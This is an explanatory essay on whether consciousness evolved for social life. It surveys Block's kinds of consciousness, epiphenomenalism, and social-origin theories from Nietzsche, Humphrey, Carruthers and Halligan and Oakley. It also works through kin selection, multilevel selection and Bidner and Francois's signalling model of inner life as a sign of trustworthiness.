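# Did consciousness evolve for social life, and can it exist without society or language?

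## What is being claimed, and about which kind of consciousness

Consciousness, in the broadest sense, means having experiences, such as seeing a red wall, tasting coffee or feeling a toothache. Scientists usually look for its basis inside a single brain, but some scientists and philosophers think other people are part of the explanation too. One proposal is that consciousness evolved because it helped individuals cooperate with or understand one another. Another is that a child becomes conscious only through contact with other people, or through learning to talk. The boldest is that a community creates consciousness, so nobody could have it entirely alone.

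These ideas are easy to confuse, partly because "consciousness" has several meanings. In 2025 the Royal Society published a theme issue on what consciousness evolved for, with contributions from 28 scholars. In their introduction, *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* (2025), Fitch, Allen and Roskies observed that researchers had mostly avoided the question. They let contributors choose their own definitions of consciousness, and the definitions did not all match. The philosopher Ned Block had already called consciousness a "mongrel" concept in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995), where he said that people begin an argument with one meaning and finish it with another.

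### One burnt hand

In extreme cases, such as touching a hot stove, a person's hand pulls away before they feel any pain, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999). At that point there is only nociception, the nervous system's detection of harm. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) currently defines pain as an experience and distinguishes it from nociception.

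A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. Block admits that he cannot define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. People can only offer synonyms and point to examples, and the usual example is pain.

The cook also works out from the pain that the stove must still be on, holds her hand under the tap and tells her husband what happened. Information about the burn is available to her for reasoning, controlling her actions and reporting, which Block calls access consciousness. He gives reporting the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access consciousness too. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is* (2025), ranks verbal report above every other measure of what someone is conscious of,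 but denies that a creature needs language to be conscious.

Block argues that a person can experience something without having access to it. He imagines someone deep in conversation who notices at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside for some time. On his reading, she heard the noise all along but had access to it only from noon. The example relies on introspection, and Fitch and colleagues leave open whether experience and access are two things or two aspects of one thing.

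The pain is also bad for her. Sentience is the capacity for felt states that are good or bad for the one who has them, and this goodness or badness is called valence. Some writers use "sentience" for any kind of experience, which would include a creature that saw colours but to which nothing felt good or bad, so the narrower sense is more useful for thinking about burns.

A moment later the cook thinks, "I am in pain." This takes self-consciousness, awareness of oneself as a subject or person. A dog with a scalded paw may have no concept of itself and so be unable to think this, but as Block remarks, no one should deny that dogs have pains. The cook may also ask herself how sure she is that the burn is mild. Judging one's own certainty is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental processes. Even an ordinary laptop scans its own internal states, a point Block borrows from the philosopher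 Georges Rey, and nobody thinks that the laptop feels anything.

Her husband has heard the hiss of breath and seen her clutch her fingers, and he concludes that she is in pain. Psychologists use the terms "mindreading" and "theory of mind" for attributing beliefs, desires and feelings to others in this way. His conclusion may be wrong, and even if it is right, it does not cause her pain.

Block drew these distinctions because he had found a fallacy in his colleagues' reasoning. Blindsight patients, who have damage to the main visual area of the brain, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Many can guess correctly what is there, but they do not use the information unprompted. These patients seem to lack both experience and access, so their case cannot show which of the two makes information usable. It is therefore a fallacy to conclude from their case that this is the function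 of experience. Social theories invite the same mistake. When the cook tells others about a burn, they can help and keep the children away from the stove. These benefits may well explain why evolution produced creatures that can report damage, but they do not yet explain why the damage hurts.

### Why a trait spread and what it does now

Biologists use the word "function" to mean either what a trait does now or why it first spread. Fitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with feathers. Living birds have down that keeps them warm, plumes that attract mates and stiff, asymmetrical wing feathers that generate lift. But flight cannot fully explain why feathers first spread, because the fossil record contains feathered dinosaurs from before powered flight. Ostriches, by contrast, descend from birds that flew, but now use their wing feathers for display or to regulate heat.

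An adaptation is a trait that spread because of an effect it had on survival or reproduction. Mikhalevich (2025), in *Consciousness at sea*, describes two alternatives. An exaptation is an old trait put to a new use, as feathers may have been if they first spread for warmth and only later served for flying. A by-product was not itself selected for, but exists because it accompanies something that was. William James, the nineteenth-century psychologist, thought that the paralysing fear of heights was a by-product of how our nerves are built. This fear varies enormously from person to person, and it does an animal that climbs well more harm than good.

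The cook's pain is useful now because it gets her sympathy and a bandage for her burnt hand, but that proves little about why pain evolved. Pain might have spread among her distant ancestors because it brought them help, or it might have spread because animals in pain rest their wounds, with sympathy becoming a benefit only much later. Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, also distinguishes the varied functions our consciousness has today from whatever function it had at the start.

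Mikhalevich also warns against assuming that consciousness is an adaptation. A by-product explanation, however, needs its own evidence of how the by-product and the adaptation are connected, not just a failure to think of a use. She applies this to the popular idea that pain evolved because its badness steers animals away from harm. Whether pain as we know it is an adaptation depends on what that badness is, which nobody has settled. If it is a kind of evaluation that a brain can carry out without feeling anything, as the philosopher Peter Carruthers's account allows, selection may have favoured the evaluation, and the feeling may be a by-product. If the badness is itself a way of feeling, it cannot exist without the feeling, and pain as we know it is the adaptation.

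### Whether pain does anything

Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain activity causes experience but that experience has no effects. T. H. Huxley, who held this view, compared mental events in 1874 to a locomotive's steam whistle, which contributes nothing to the engine's work. On this view, the same event in the cook's nervous system makes her cradle her hand and makes her feel pain. The pain seems to cause the cradling only because the two always occur together.

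If experience has no effect on behaviour, selection cannot have favoured pain. If two animals had identical brains and behaviour but only one felt its burns, both would pull away equally fast, guard the wound for equally long and have equally many young, so selection would not favour the one that felt pain. *William James's Objection to Epiphenomenalism* (Klein, 2019) traces this argument to James and calls it uncontroversial. Epiphenomenalists accept it and usually reply, as the philosopher Frank Jackson did in 1982, that selection favoured the brain process and the feeling came with it as a by-product.

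James had a further argument that is harder to dismiss. Harmful things such as burns, hunger and suffocation feel bad, while beneficial things such as food and rest feel good. If feelings had no effects, selection could not have produced this match, and burns might just as well have felt pleasant. Klein adds that the pattern is complex and much the same in everyone (passing a gallstone hurts more than chapped lips in any culture), and biologists treat such stable complexity as a mark of adaptation. An epiphenomenalist can answer that "pleasure" is our name for whatever experience accompanies activity in the brain's reward system, so the match follows once selection has shaped that system to respond to beneficial things. This answer is coherent, but it relies heavily on fixing what the word "pleasure" refers to, and James was asking about how a burn feels.

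Most people who write about the evolution of consciousness side with James against epiphenomenalism. Lacalli sets that view aside as unhelpful to investigators and unlikely on evolutionary grounds. Fitch and colleagues do much the same, though they concede that a committed opponent could accuse them of begging the question. A social theorist who thinks pain spread because it helped with life in groups must accept that pain does something, but one who claims only that selection favoured reporting one's injuries, or guessing at other people's, can stay neutral.

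### Four claims

"Consciousness is social" can mean any of the following.

1. The origin claim: consciousness first evolved, or spread, because of a social benefit.
2. The developmental claim: an individual becomes conscious only through dealings with others or through language.
3. The constitutive claim: being conscious partly consists in standing in social or linguistic relations.
4. The concept claim: our idea of consciousness is a social product, whether or not consciousness itself is.

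*Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) distinguishes social activity that causes a thing to exist from social activity without which it could not be that thing. The developmental and constitutive claims sound alike, but they differ in the same way. People cause watches to exist, but an object with the same inner workings could in principle have always existed without anyone making it. A gathering, however, is a cocktail party only if people take it to be one. This makes a cocktail party a social construct, which, like money, exists because people collectively treat it as existing.

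Any one of the four claims could be true of the burnt hand while the other three were false. Suppose pain spread long ago because injured animals that showed distress got help from their companions, and the cook inherited the nerves that produce it. The origin claim would then be true. The other three would still be false if she would have felt the burn even after growing up alone, feels it now in an empty kitchen, and could form the idea of pain by herself.

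Or suppose that pain spread because it makes animals rest their wounds, but that a human infant's brain begins to produce it only after months of contact with a carer. Then the developmental claim is true and the origin claim is false. The constitutive claim is also false, because an adult castaway would still feel pain. Her carers helped cause her capacity for pain, but they are not part of the pain.

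The constitutive claim can be true without a developmental one, but it is hard to picture on its own because most social relations take time to enter, and people who believe it tend to accept some developmental claim too. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth, whatever she has learned and whomever she has met. If being in pain were like being an aunt, the cook's state would count as pain because of her place in a community, with no upbringing required, and an exact duplicate of her with no such place would not be in pain. This is a strange thing to believe about a burn, but less strange about being ashamed or thinking of oneself as a person with rights.

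The concept claim is only about where the cook got her idea of pain as something private and inner. She may have learned it from the people who taught her the word, even if pain itself is ancient, inborn and doesn't depend on other people. IASP comes close to this combination in the notes to its definition of pain. It states that individuals learn the concept of pain through their life experiences (which need not all be social), and that a human or an animal unable to communicate may still be in pain.

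It matters which kind of consciousness a claim is about, because one can consistently hold that a burn hurts a newborn and that the thought "I am in pain" takes years of talking with other people. Block made this point in 1995 against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who had proposed that human consciousness is largely a product of culture. Block found the proposal ridiculous as a claim about experience, since it would mean that people biologically like us might once have eaten and drunk without experiencing anything. He found it true but banal as a claim about thinking of oneself as the chairman of a department. His case about experience rests more on incredulity than on argument, but he is plainly right that evidence about how people come to think of themselves in such ways is not evidence about how they come to have experiences.

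### Rivals that may not disagree

LeDoux applies the same caution to evolution. He uses the psychologist Endel Tulving's division of human consciousness into three kinds and gives each its own function. Anoetic consciousness is tacit, like the cook's unspoken sense that the smarting hand is hers, and LeDoux suggests that it let early mammals forage, choose mates and avoid danger more flexibly. Noetic consciousness is explicit awareness of facts, such as that this is a burn and that burns need cold water, and it may have helped primates predict the results of their actions. Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of oneself as existing through time, which lets the cook remember her last burn and dread tomorrow's blister. LeDoux links its full human form to language. He calls all this speculative and doubts that anyone can show that other mammals have conscious states at all. But if he is even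 roughly right, a biologist who says that consciousness evolved for foraging and a psychologist who says that it needed language could both be correct, because they could be describing different kinds of consciousness.

The other papers in the Royal Society issue vary in a similar way. Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg link experience to open-ended learning. Simon Brown and Jonathan Birch link valence to the weighing of competing needs, as when an animal is hungry and in danger at once. Of the sixteen papers that Fitch and colleagues summarise, only Kristin Andrews and Noam Miller's proposes that social coordination drove the evolution of sentience. Fitch and colleagues expect many of the proposals to prove right about different facets of consciousness.

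But some of the disagreement is real. Brown and Birch, like Andrews and Miller, write about states that feel good or bad. An animal could use such states both to choose between food and safety and to stay close to its group, just as a bird uses feathers both to keep warm and to fly. The two accounts conflict only over which use originally drove the evolution of feeling, and Andrews and Miller do take a position on that.

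## Arguments that human consciousness evolved for social life

Andrews and Miller's proposal is about feeling, and it covers many kinds of animal. The older arguments for a social origin are mostly about people's ability to know what they feel, think it over and tell someone else, which is more elaborate than feeling itself. These arguments rely more on reasoning than on evidence. Each is an inference from what this ability would have been useful for to why it evolved, so much depends on whether each step follows from the last.

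### Nietzsche's endangered animal

Friedrich Nietzsche gave an early version of this argument in section 354 of *The Gay Science*, which he added to the book in 1887. His reasoning was roughly as follows.

1. People could think, feel, want, remember and act without being conscious of any of it, and most of the time they do.
2. Consciousness must therefore have some use other than running an individual's life.
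3. Early humans were weak and endangered and needed help. To ask for it, they had to know what was wrong with them, how they felt and what they thought.
4. Conscious thinking takes place in words, and words are signs for communicating.
5. So consciousness developed because people needed to communicate, and a human who lived alone like a beast of prey would not have needed it.

Nietzsche lists feeling among the things that go on without consciousness, so he cannot mean experience in general. Riccardi, in *Nietzsche on the Superficiality of Consciousness*, argues that Nietzsche means self-consciousness, because he compares consciousness to seeing oneself in a mirror and treats it as something other animals lack. Katsafanas (2005), in *Nietzsche's Theory of Mind*, argues instead that, for Nietzsche, a mental state is conscious when its content takes the form of concepts. A reviewer of *The Nietzschean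 Self* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objected that Nietzsche links consciousness to language in section 354 but never says there that it is conceptual. On either reading, a creature with no others to communicate with could still feel pain.

The third step is the weakest. A hungry newborn can bring its mother by crying, without first working out that it is hungry. Nietzsche himself counted looks and gestures as communication, and many of these need no self-knowledge. His argument is stronger when someone needs help of a new and specific kind.

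In *Consciousness and Rationality Explained*, the computer scientist John Rushby (2015) imagines a pre-human ancestor who tries to drag a fallen tree across a ravine to use as a bridge, but the tree is too heavy. A second individual watches and does nothing because he does not know what the first is trying to do. According to Rushby, the first does not know either, because fast, automatic processes made him pull at the tree and he has no insight into them. He cannot copy his brain state into his neighbour's, since no two brains are wired alike. He needs a simplified version of his goal that the other can understand, which he could then convey in words or by mime. Rushby thinks consciousness is the part of the brain that inspects the rest and produces such summaries.

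If Rushby is right, his idea explains why people have access to their own goals and can report them, but not why having a goal feels like anything. He dismisses the felt quality of experience as an epiphenomenon. He also admits that he doesn't know how to turn his idea into a falsifiable theory.

Neither argument shows that a loner would have no use for self-knowledge. Someone crossing a frozen lake alone is safer if she notices that she is unsure about the ice. Rushby grants that the system which prepares explanations for others could also work within a single individual, and suggests this is what human reasoning is. If so, it is hard to tell from the system's usefulness alone whether its social or its individual use came first.

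### Humphrey's natural psychologist

Members of a group also need to predict what the others will do. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that primates owe their intelligence mainly to this problem, because handling companions takes more cleverness than finding food. Over the next ten years, up to his book *The Inner Eye* (1986), he extended the argument to consciousness.

Humphrey argues that a social animal has to be a natural psychologist. Its companions' behaviour has too many hidden causes for it to understand them well just by watching, but their minds are much like its own. If it can observe that hunger makes it bad-tempered and that fear makes it run, it has a working model of them too. Animals with this inner view would have predicted others better and left more young, so selection favoured introspection.

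This is an argument about self-consciousness. It could explain why the burnt cook's husband, who has burned his own hand before, knows at once why she wants the cold tap. But it assumes that he felt a pain he could observe and learn from, and that people observe their own minds well enough to learn much about anyone else's.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers doubted this in *How we know our own minds* (2009). He argued that the ability to read other people evolved first, and that people know their own beliefs and decisions by turning this ability on themselves, using similar clues, such as their recent actions and their situation. His main evidence is that people confidently give false reasons for their own behaviour. In split-brain patients, the main connection between the two halves of the brain has been surgically cut. When an experimenter prompts the half that cannot speak to start an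 action, the patient uses the other half to explain it, and invents a reason without any sense of guessing.

This counts against the view that people know their own minds directly. But split-brain patients are unusual, and a person who sometimes has to guess may still have direct knowledge at other times. Carruthers makes an exception for sensations and mental images, which he thinks people can know without interpretation. The cook, for example, can know that her fingers hurt without seeing herself clutch them.

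Nietzsche had already argued in his earlier book *Daybreak* that awareness of other minds comes before awareness of one's own. Riccardi's *Inner opacity* cites a passage there in which an animal judges what impression it makes on other animals and from this learns to look back at itself. On Riccardi's reading, the words a human community uses for other people's mental states then shape what each person finds in his own mind. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has a similar theory, in which awareness comes from the brain's machinery for perceiving other people.

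Humphrey and Carruthers both give self-knowledge a social origin, but they disagree about what selection favoured. Humphrey argues that selection favoured self-knowledge because it helped people understand other people's minds. Carruthers thinks the ability to understand other minds was itself favoured, and that self-knowledge was a by-product.

Everett (2014), in *Other Minds and the Origins of Consciousness*, also treats introspection as a by-product of representing other minds, and gives a good example of using both abilities together. Two people look at one object from different sides, and one takes it for a rectangle and the other for a circle. If each can represent both how it looks to him and how it looks to the other, they can work out that it is a cylinder. Everett thinks solitary creatures would gain too little from this ability to justify the resources it uses. That seems too strong,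 since someone alone can walk round the object and compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago.

Everett suspects that mind reading began with predators and prey rather than with cooperation, because a cheetah gains by anticipating a gazelle's next turn and the gazelle gains by anticipating the cheetah. If so, Nietzsche's solitary beast of prey would also have had a reason to read minds.

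Everett also defends a higher-order theory of consciousness, which would extend all these arguments from self-knowledge to experience. On this theory, a mental state is conscious only if its owner can represent the state itself, and not just the thing it is about. Until someone notices an itch, it is only a set of nerve signals that make her scratch. It becomes a feeling when she can represent it as the way things seem to her. If the theory is correct, whatever explains why people began to represent their own states also explains why they have experiences. The theory also implies that an animal unable to represent its own states would feel nothing. Anyone who agrees with Block that dogs obviously have pains must either credit dogs with this ability or reject the theory.

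In his later work, including an article from 2025, Humphrey treats phenomenal consciousness as a separate problem from introspection and gives it a different function. He now thinks the felt quality of sensation gives a creature a self that seems to matter and a life it wants to keep. But the economists Bidner and Francois (2021) observe in *The Evolution of Consciousness* that valuing experience gives no evolutionary advantage unless it helps a creature survive or reproduce. Humphrey therefore needs a further claim, for example that animals that value their lives take better care of them.

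He also limits phenomenal consciousness to birds and mammals. Many of these animals, such as tigers, live mostly alone, and only humans have language. If he is right about which animals have experience, the need to talk cannot have first produced it, though his earlier argument could still be right about introspection.

### Company, planning and regret

In 1987, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that consciousness belongs to the relation between brains more than to any single brain. In his view, people are conscious when they communicate with somebody, and someone thinking alone is addressing an imagined listener. This need for a listener keeps people attached to their group, where humans survive best, and Barlow took this to be the biological role of consciousness. People need not be aware of this benefit, just as people in love need not be thinking about offspring.

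Barlow's first premise fits some kinds of thinking well, such as when people rehearse what they will say to an absent friend or defend themselves to an absent critic. But it fits a burn badly, because the cook's hand hurts before she has imagined telling anyone. A creature that can imagine a listener must also already have a fairly rich mind. The wish for company needs its own explanation too, since an animal can be strongly drawn to its group without imagining conversations.

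The psychologists Roy Baumeister and E. J. Masicampo made a more limited proposal in 2010, that conscious thought is for social and cultural life. By conscious thought they meant the human ability to string ideas together and simulate events that are not happening now. Someone can go over yesterday's quarrel, imagine how it might have gone differently and prepare an apology for tomorrow. Responding to one's immediate surroundings does not require this ability, but living in a human culture constantly does, because people have to explain themselves, keep promises and follow rules that refer to the future. In a second paper, in 2013, Baumeister and Masicampo added that conscious thought does not guide actions from moment to moment.

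Their claim is about reasoning built on consciousness, so it could be true even if experience is far older than humanity. People plausibly now use much of this ability for culture. But simulation also helps someone alone plan a route home before dark or work out why a trap failed. Showing that social life drove its evolution would require evidence that the ability grew with the demands of group life, or that people simulate social events better than equally difficult events of other kinds.

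Rushby takes Baumeister, Masicampo and their colleague DeWall to be saying that conscious thought makes groups more effective, whereas he thinks groups that invent new joint actions could not work without it. (He regards the cooperation of wolves and social insects as programmed by evolution.) Yet he says that their experiments support both theories equally, in which case the results cannot decide between them.

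Chris Frith and Thomas Metzinger (2016) used the example of regret to argue that conscious experience helps to bring a group's norms into an individual's control of her own behaviour. Groups do better when their members sometimes put the group's interests above their own. Someone who regrets what she did is painfully aware that she could have acted otherwise, which gives her a reason to act differently next time. If she has absorbed her group's standards, she will feel regret when she has let the group down.

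This argument involves self-consciousness, because a person who regrets something must think of herself as the one who chose. It also involves sentience, because regret feels bad. Unlike Nietzsche's and Humphrey's arguments, it gives a function for that bad feeling.

However, regret is not always social. A hunter who chose the wrong valley can regret it even if nobody else was involved, and may choose better the next day. Regret could have started as a way of learning from one's own mistakes, and groups could have made use of it later. Frith and Metzinger would also have to show that the pain of regret does something that an unconscious error signal could not.

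### Halligan and Oakley's rainbow

The psychologists Peter Halligan and David Oakley agree that consciousness is connected to social life, but they deny that awareness itself has any effect. In *Chasing the Rainbow* (Oakley and Halligan, 2017), they divide what people ordinarily call consciousness into two parts. The "personal narrative" is made up of its contents, such as thoughts, feelings, intentions and memories, and "personal awareness" is the experience that accompanies them.

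In Oakley and Halligan's model, non-conscious brain systems do all the thinking and deciding. These systems select a small part of the results and assemble it into the personal narrative, which is called internal broadcasting. In external broadcasting, a person shares some of the narrative with other people through speech, gesture or writing. What people share also accumulates in books, customs and laws that strangers can use, which is called cultural broadcasting. Awareness accompanies the narrative but does not influence it or anything the brain does next.

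Part of Oakley and Halligan's evidence is that thoughts tend to arrive already formed. The children's author Enid Blyton described waiting at her typewriter for the first sentence to come, and she sometimes laughed at her characters' jokes as if someone else had written them. Oakley and Halligan also cite Benjamin Libet's experiments from the 1980s, in which the brain began preparing a movement before the person was aware of intending to move. This suggests that awareness doesn't start such movements, but it might still matter when a person goes over what she did or plans the next week, which are the tasks Baumeister and Masicampo assign to conscious thought.

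If awareness does nothing, selection cannot have favoured it, and in 2017 Oakley and Halligan accepted this. Their argument then was:

1. People who share parts of their personal narratives can predict one another and cooperate, which helps them survive and reproduce.
2. Selection therefore favoured brains that build and share such narratives.
3. Awareness accompanies the narrative but has no effects.
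4. So the narrative is an adaptation, and awareness is a by-product with no function, as a rainbow is a by-product of sunlight and rain.

The conclusion follows, but it explains the origin of the narrative and leaves awareness unexplained. As Mikhalevich warns, a by-product explanation needs evidence of how the by-product and the adaptation are connected. Oakley and Halligan leave that connection to future science, and they even assume that early personal narratives may have existed without awareness. But if people could once build and share narratives without experiencing anything, it is puzzling that experience accompanies them now. *A new hypothesis about consciousness* (2018), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, raised a similar worry in response to a popular version of the theory: if the brain does all its useful work without awareness, it is unclear why anything reaches awareness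 at all.

Later versions are less consistent. Halligan and Oakley (2021), in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*, still attribute the evolutionary advantage to communicating the narrative, not to awareness. But in a later essay, *A social evolutionary purpose for consciousness* (Interalia Magazine), they say that awareness itself evolved to promote the survival of individuals and the species, and call it a tool for sharing ideas and feelings, while repeating that it has no causal influence on the mind or behaviour. They open a popular article from the same period, *Scientists unveil a fascinating new perspective on human consciousness* (2024), by asking why the experience of consciousness evolved.

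These statements contradict each other if "evolved to" has its usual biological meaning, because a trait without effects cannot be an adaptation. The later essay makes sense only if "awareness" is loose shorthand for the brain processes that produce both awareness and the narrative. The theory would then return to the 2017 position, in which awareness has no social purpose.

In a commentary on *Chasing the Rainbow*, Clapson (2018) argued that Oakley and Halligan contradicted their own theory that consciousness has no causal role. They had written that humans feel compelled to explain awareness by giving it a purpose. Clapson reasoned that if this feeling leads people to offer explanations, then consciousness does cause something. The only way he saw to avoid this conclusion was to say that feelings can be non-conscious, which he found hard to take seriously.

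Oakley and Halligan had already given part of a reply. They accept that awareness does not cause what people say about it, and that non-conscious systems produce those words as they do any others. By "feel compelled" they could mean that the brain tends to produce such explanations. This removes the contradiction, but it has the odd consequence that people would say exactly the same things about their inner lives if they had none. Consciousness would not cause anything people say about it, including what Oakley and Halligan say.

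Clapson also objected to the rainbow comparison because rainbows appear to viewers, whereas nobody views consciousness from outside it. A simpler problem is that a rainbow does have effects, though not on the raindrops that produce it. Light from it reaches people's eyes, and Oakley and Halligan themselves describe the myths that several cultures invented as a result. The comparison is therefore much better suited to the idea that awareness doesn't control the processes that produce it than to the idea that awareness has no effects at all.

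Clapson proposes a more drastic alternative, that consciousness does not exist and the brain produces physical signs that let people act together. In his account, when one person hands another a cup of coffee, each brain generates a sign that picks out the cup. This gives the signs a clear social function, but only by denying the experience that the other theories are meant to explain.

### Why "for the survival of the species" is not enough

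Halligan and Oakley often say that sharing the personal narrative helps the species survive, and in 2017 they named the benefit to the group as the main evolutionary driver. But even if the personal narrative, at least, does have effects, a benefit to the species doesn't explain why a trait spread within it. A heritable trait spreads when its carriers leave more descendants than other members of the same species do.

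If some members of a band tell the others where they saw lions, they lose time they could have spent finding food. The warnings make everybody safer, but silent members hear them without losing that time, so they do slightly better than the tellers and leave slightly more children. Unless something offsets this advantage, telling becomes rarer in each generation, even if the whole band would be better off with more of it.

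Telling others may not be a sacrifice, because a person who shares news may receive news in return, win allies or persuade others to do what she wants. The 2021 paper describes an advantage to individuals. According to the 2017 paper, the brain selects what to tell others partly so that the speaker appears purposeful and consistent, and looking reliable benefits the speaker. *Consciousness Results when Communication Modifies the Form of Self-Estimated Fitness* (van Hateren, 2014) likewise ties the origin of consciousness to communication in which both partners gain, as a mother and infant do when they bond. If the speaker gains enough, selection acting on individuals can explain why people tell others things, without appeal to the good of the species.

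If telling does cost the speaker, kin selection might explain why people do it. Relatives share genes, so a gene that makes someone help her relatives can spread through their children as well as her own. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, such a gene spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. The benefit must be more than twice the cost for full siblings, whose *r* is one half, and more than eight times the cost for first cousins, whose *r* is one eighth. Oakley and Halligan suggest that sharing first paid off within families and then among wider groups of close genetic relatives, which fits this explanation. They would still have to estimate the costs and benefits and show that the listeners were mostly kin.

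Multilevel selection is another possibility. Its supporters argue that selection acts between groups as well as within them, so a trait can become less common within every group and still spread overall. For example, one group of 100 people might have 80 tellers and another group of 100 might have 20. Silent people might average 1 + 2p children, where p is the share of tellers in their group, and tellers might average 0.2 fewer than silent people in the same group.

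| | Tellers among the parents | Children of tellers | Children of silent members | Tellers' share of the children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 192 | 52 | 79% |
| Second group | 20% | 24 | 112 | 18% |
| Both together | 50% | 216 | 164 | 57% |

If children take after their parents, the tellers' share falls in each group but rises from 50% to 57% overall, because the group with more tellers has far more children. This overall rise depends on the groups having different shares of tellers. If both had started with 50 tellers, the tellers' share would have fallen to about 47% in each group and overall. The groups also have to stay different over many generations, or the silent members gradually take over. They can stay different if, for example, successful groups split and tellers tend to end up together.

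In the later essay, Halligan and Oakley do appeal to a cultural form of multilevel selection. They cite work by David Sloan Wilson and colleagues in which cultural traits spread by helping individuals compete within groups or groups compete with other groups, with genetic change following more slowly. This is a real mechanism, and it could explain why some customs and laws outlasted others. For it to explain why human brains build personal narratives, early cultures must also have differed in how much their members shared, those differences must have lasted, and people whose genes made them better at sharing must have had more children as a result. Many of Halligan and Oakley's examples, such as democracy, television and social media, are far too recent to have shaped the brain in this way.

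## A mathematical model of inner life as a signal of trustworthiness

Kin selection and competition between groups can each explain why people help others even when helping leaves them worse off. Another possible explanation is that helpers find one another and work together, whether or not they are related. But cheats also want helpers as partners, and will try to pass for helpers. *Why Are We Conscious?* (Bidner and Francois, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which consciousness evolves because it makes cheats easier to tell from helpers. People in the model choose partners by what they say about their inner lives, and a cheat loses something by describing feelings he doesn't have.

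Biologists call this difficulty the green-beard problem, after a thought experiment by Richard Dawkins. Suppose a gene gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The carriers do well until a mutant grows the beard but doesn't help. *A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (2026) describes a real example. Yeast cells with the gene make a surface protein that sticks them to other cells with the gene, and the resulting clumps protect them from stress. When cells without the gene grow among them, the cells that make the protein do worse.

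The economist Robert Frank suggested in the 1980s that emotions are a better signal of trustworthiness than a beard, because people who feel sympathy or guilt show it in their faces and posture. Koliofotis (2021), in *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality*, defends a version of this idea but accepts that Frank's model leaves out cheats who show the honest sign. Bidner and Francois include such cheats from the start. They also say explicitly that they are explaining phenomenal consciousness, so their claim is about how experience itself originated.

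### The parts of the model

Everyone in the model is either a cooperator (type 1) or a non-cooperator, or cheat (type 0). They work in pairs, and each person's payoff depends on both types. Writing u(own type, partner's type) for the payoff, Bidner and Francois assume that

u(1,0) ≤ u(0,0) ≤ u(1,1) ≤ u(0,1).

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators do better than two cheats, but you do at least as well by cheating whether your partner cooperates or cheats.

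Each person also has a consciousness level *q*, which can be 0, 1, 2 and so on. Bidner and Francois describe an experience as "merely a label" that a system attaches to its own brain activity, and *q* is the number of different labels it has. At *q* = 0 there is no inner life. At *q* = 1 a single label accompanies only some brain states. Cooperators and non-cooperators label some of the same events differently, so a cooperator who cheats a partner feels guilty and a non-cooperator feels little or nothing.

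A label has no effect on what someone is doing at the time, or on how much a pair produces. It becomes useful later, when the person reports it, so this is not epiphenomenalism. Each person describes either his own inner life or the kind the other type would have, and is then paired at random with someone who gives the same kind of description. A cooperator only has to be honest. A cheat who wants a cooperator for a partner must work out what a cooperator would feel in many different situations, including the shame, the racing heart and the urge to confess. This effort lowers his payoff by F(*q*), which rises with *q* because a richer inner life is harder to imitate. Having an inner life also reduces a person's payoff by B(*q*), which rises with *q* because more labels take more energy to produce.

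Evolution then works on both traits. At a given level of *q*, let p be the share of cooperators, and let W₁ and W₀ be the average fitness of cooperators and cheats. The share changes according to the replicator equation, which biologists use for types that multiply in proportion to their success:

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(W₁ − W₀).

Cooperators become more common when they are fitter than cheats and less common when they are less fit. Their share stops changing when the two types are equally fit or one has died out.

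Bidner and Francois next compare the long-run fitness of people at each level of *q*. A population starts at *q* = 0 and moves up a level only if people at the next level are fitter. It therefore stops at the first fitness peak it reaches, even if a higher one lies further on.

### A worked example

Suppose a cooperator gets 1 with a cheat and 4 with another cooperator, while a cheat gets 2 with another cheat and 7 with a cooperator. Let F(*q*) = 2 + 0.3(*q* − 1) and B(*q*) = 0.3 + 0.2(*q* − 1).

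At *q* = 0, nobody can tell the types apart. Cheats do better than cooperators whoever they meet, so cooperators die out and everybody ends up with a payoff of 2.

At *q* = 1, faking reduces a cheat's payoff by 2. Once the population has settled, every cheat fakes, so the chance of getting a cooperator as a partner is *p*. A cooperator gets 1 + 3*p* on average, and a faker gets 2 + 5*p* − 2, or 5*p*. These are equal when *p* is one half. Fakers do better than cooperators when *p* is higher and worse when it is lower, so *p* returns to one half and both types get 2.5. Subtracting 0.3 for their inner lives leaves 2.2, which is 0.2 more than people with no inner life get.

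The same calculation for higher levels gives the following results.

| *q* | Cost of faking | Share of cooperators | Average payoff, after any faking | Biological cost | Net gain over *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.3 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 65% | 2.95 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 80% | 3.40 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 95% | 3.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
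| 5 | 3.2 | 100% | 4.00 | 1.1 | 0.90 |

Each step up to *q* = 4 deducts more from a faker's payoff, which leaves fewer cheats and gives everyone better partners. At *q* = 5 the cheats would die out, since a faker surrounded by cooperators would get 7 − 3.2 = 3.8, less than the cooperators' 4. But cooperators already make up 95% of the population at *q* = 4, so the last step would add only 0.15 to the average payoff and 0.2 to the biological cost, and evolution stops at *q* = 4.

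### When a rich inner life evolves

Bidner and Francois call consciousness trivial if it stops at *q* = 0 or *q* = 1, and they prove three propositions about when it is nontrivial.

Proposition 1 is that *q* can rise above 1 only if

u(1,1) − u(1,0) < u(0,1) − u(0,0).

In words, a cheat must gain more than a cooperator does from having a cooperator as a partner instead of a cheat. In the example, a cheat gains 5 and a cooperator gains 3.

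The reason is that *q* stops rising as soon as either type dies out. If the cheats have gone, everyone already has a cooperator for a partner, so a richer inner life would be a greater burden without bringing anyone a better partner. If the cooperators have gone, there are no good partners to find, so people with an inner life bear its burden without any benefit and do worse than people without one.

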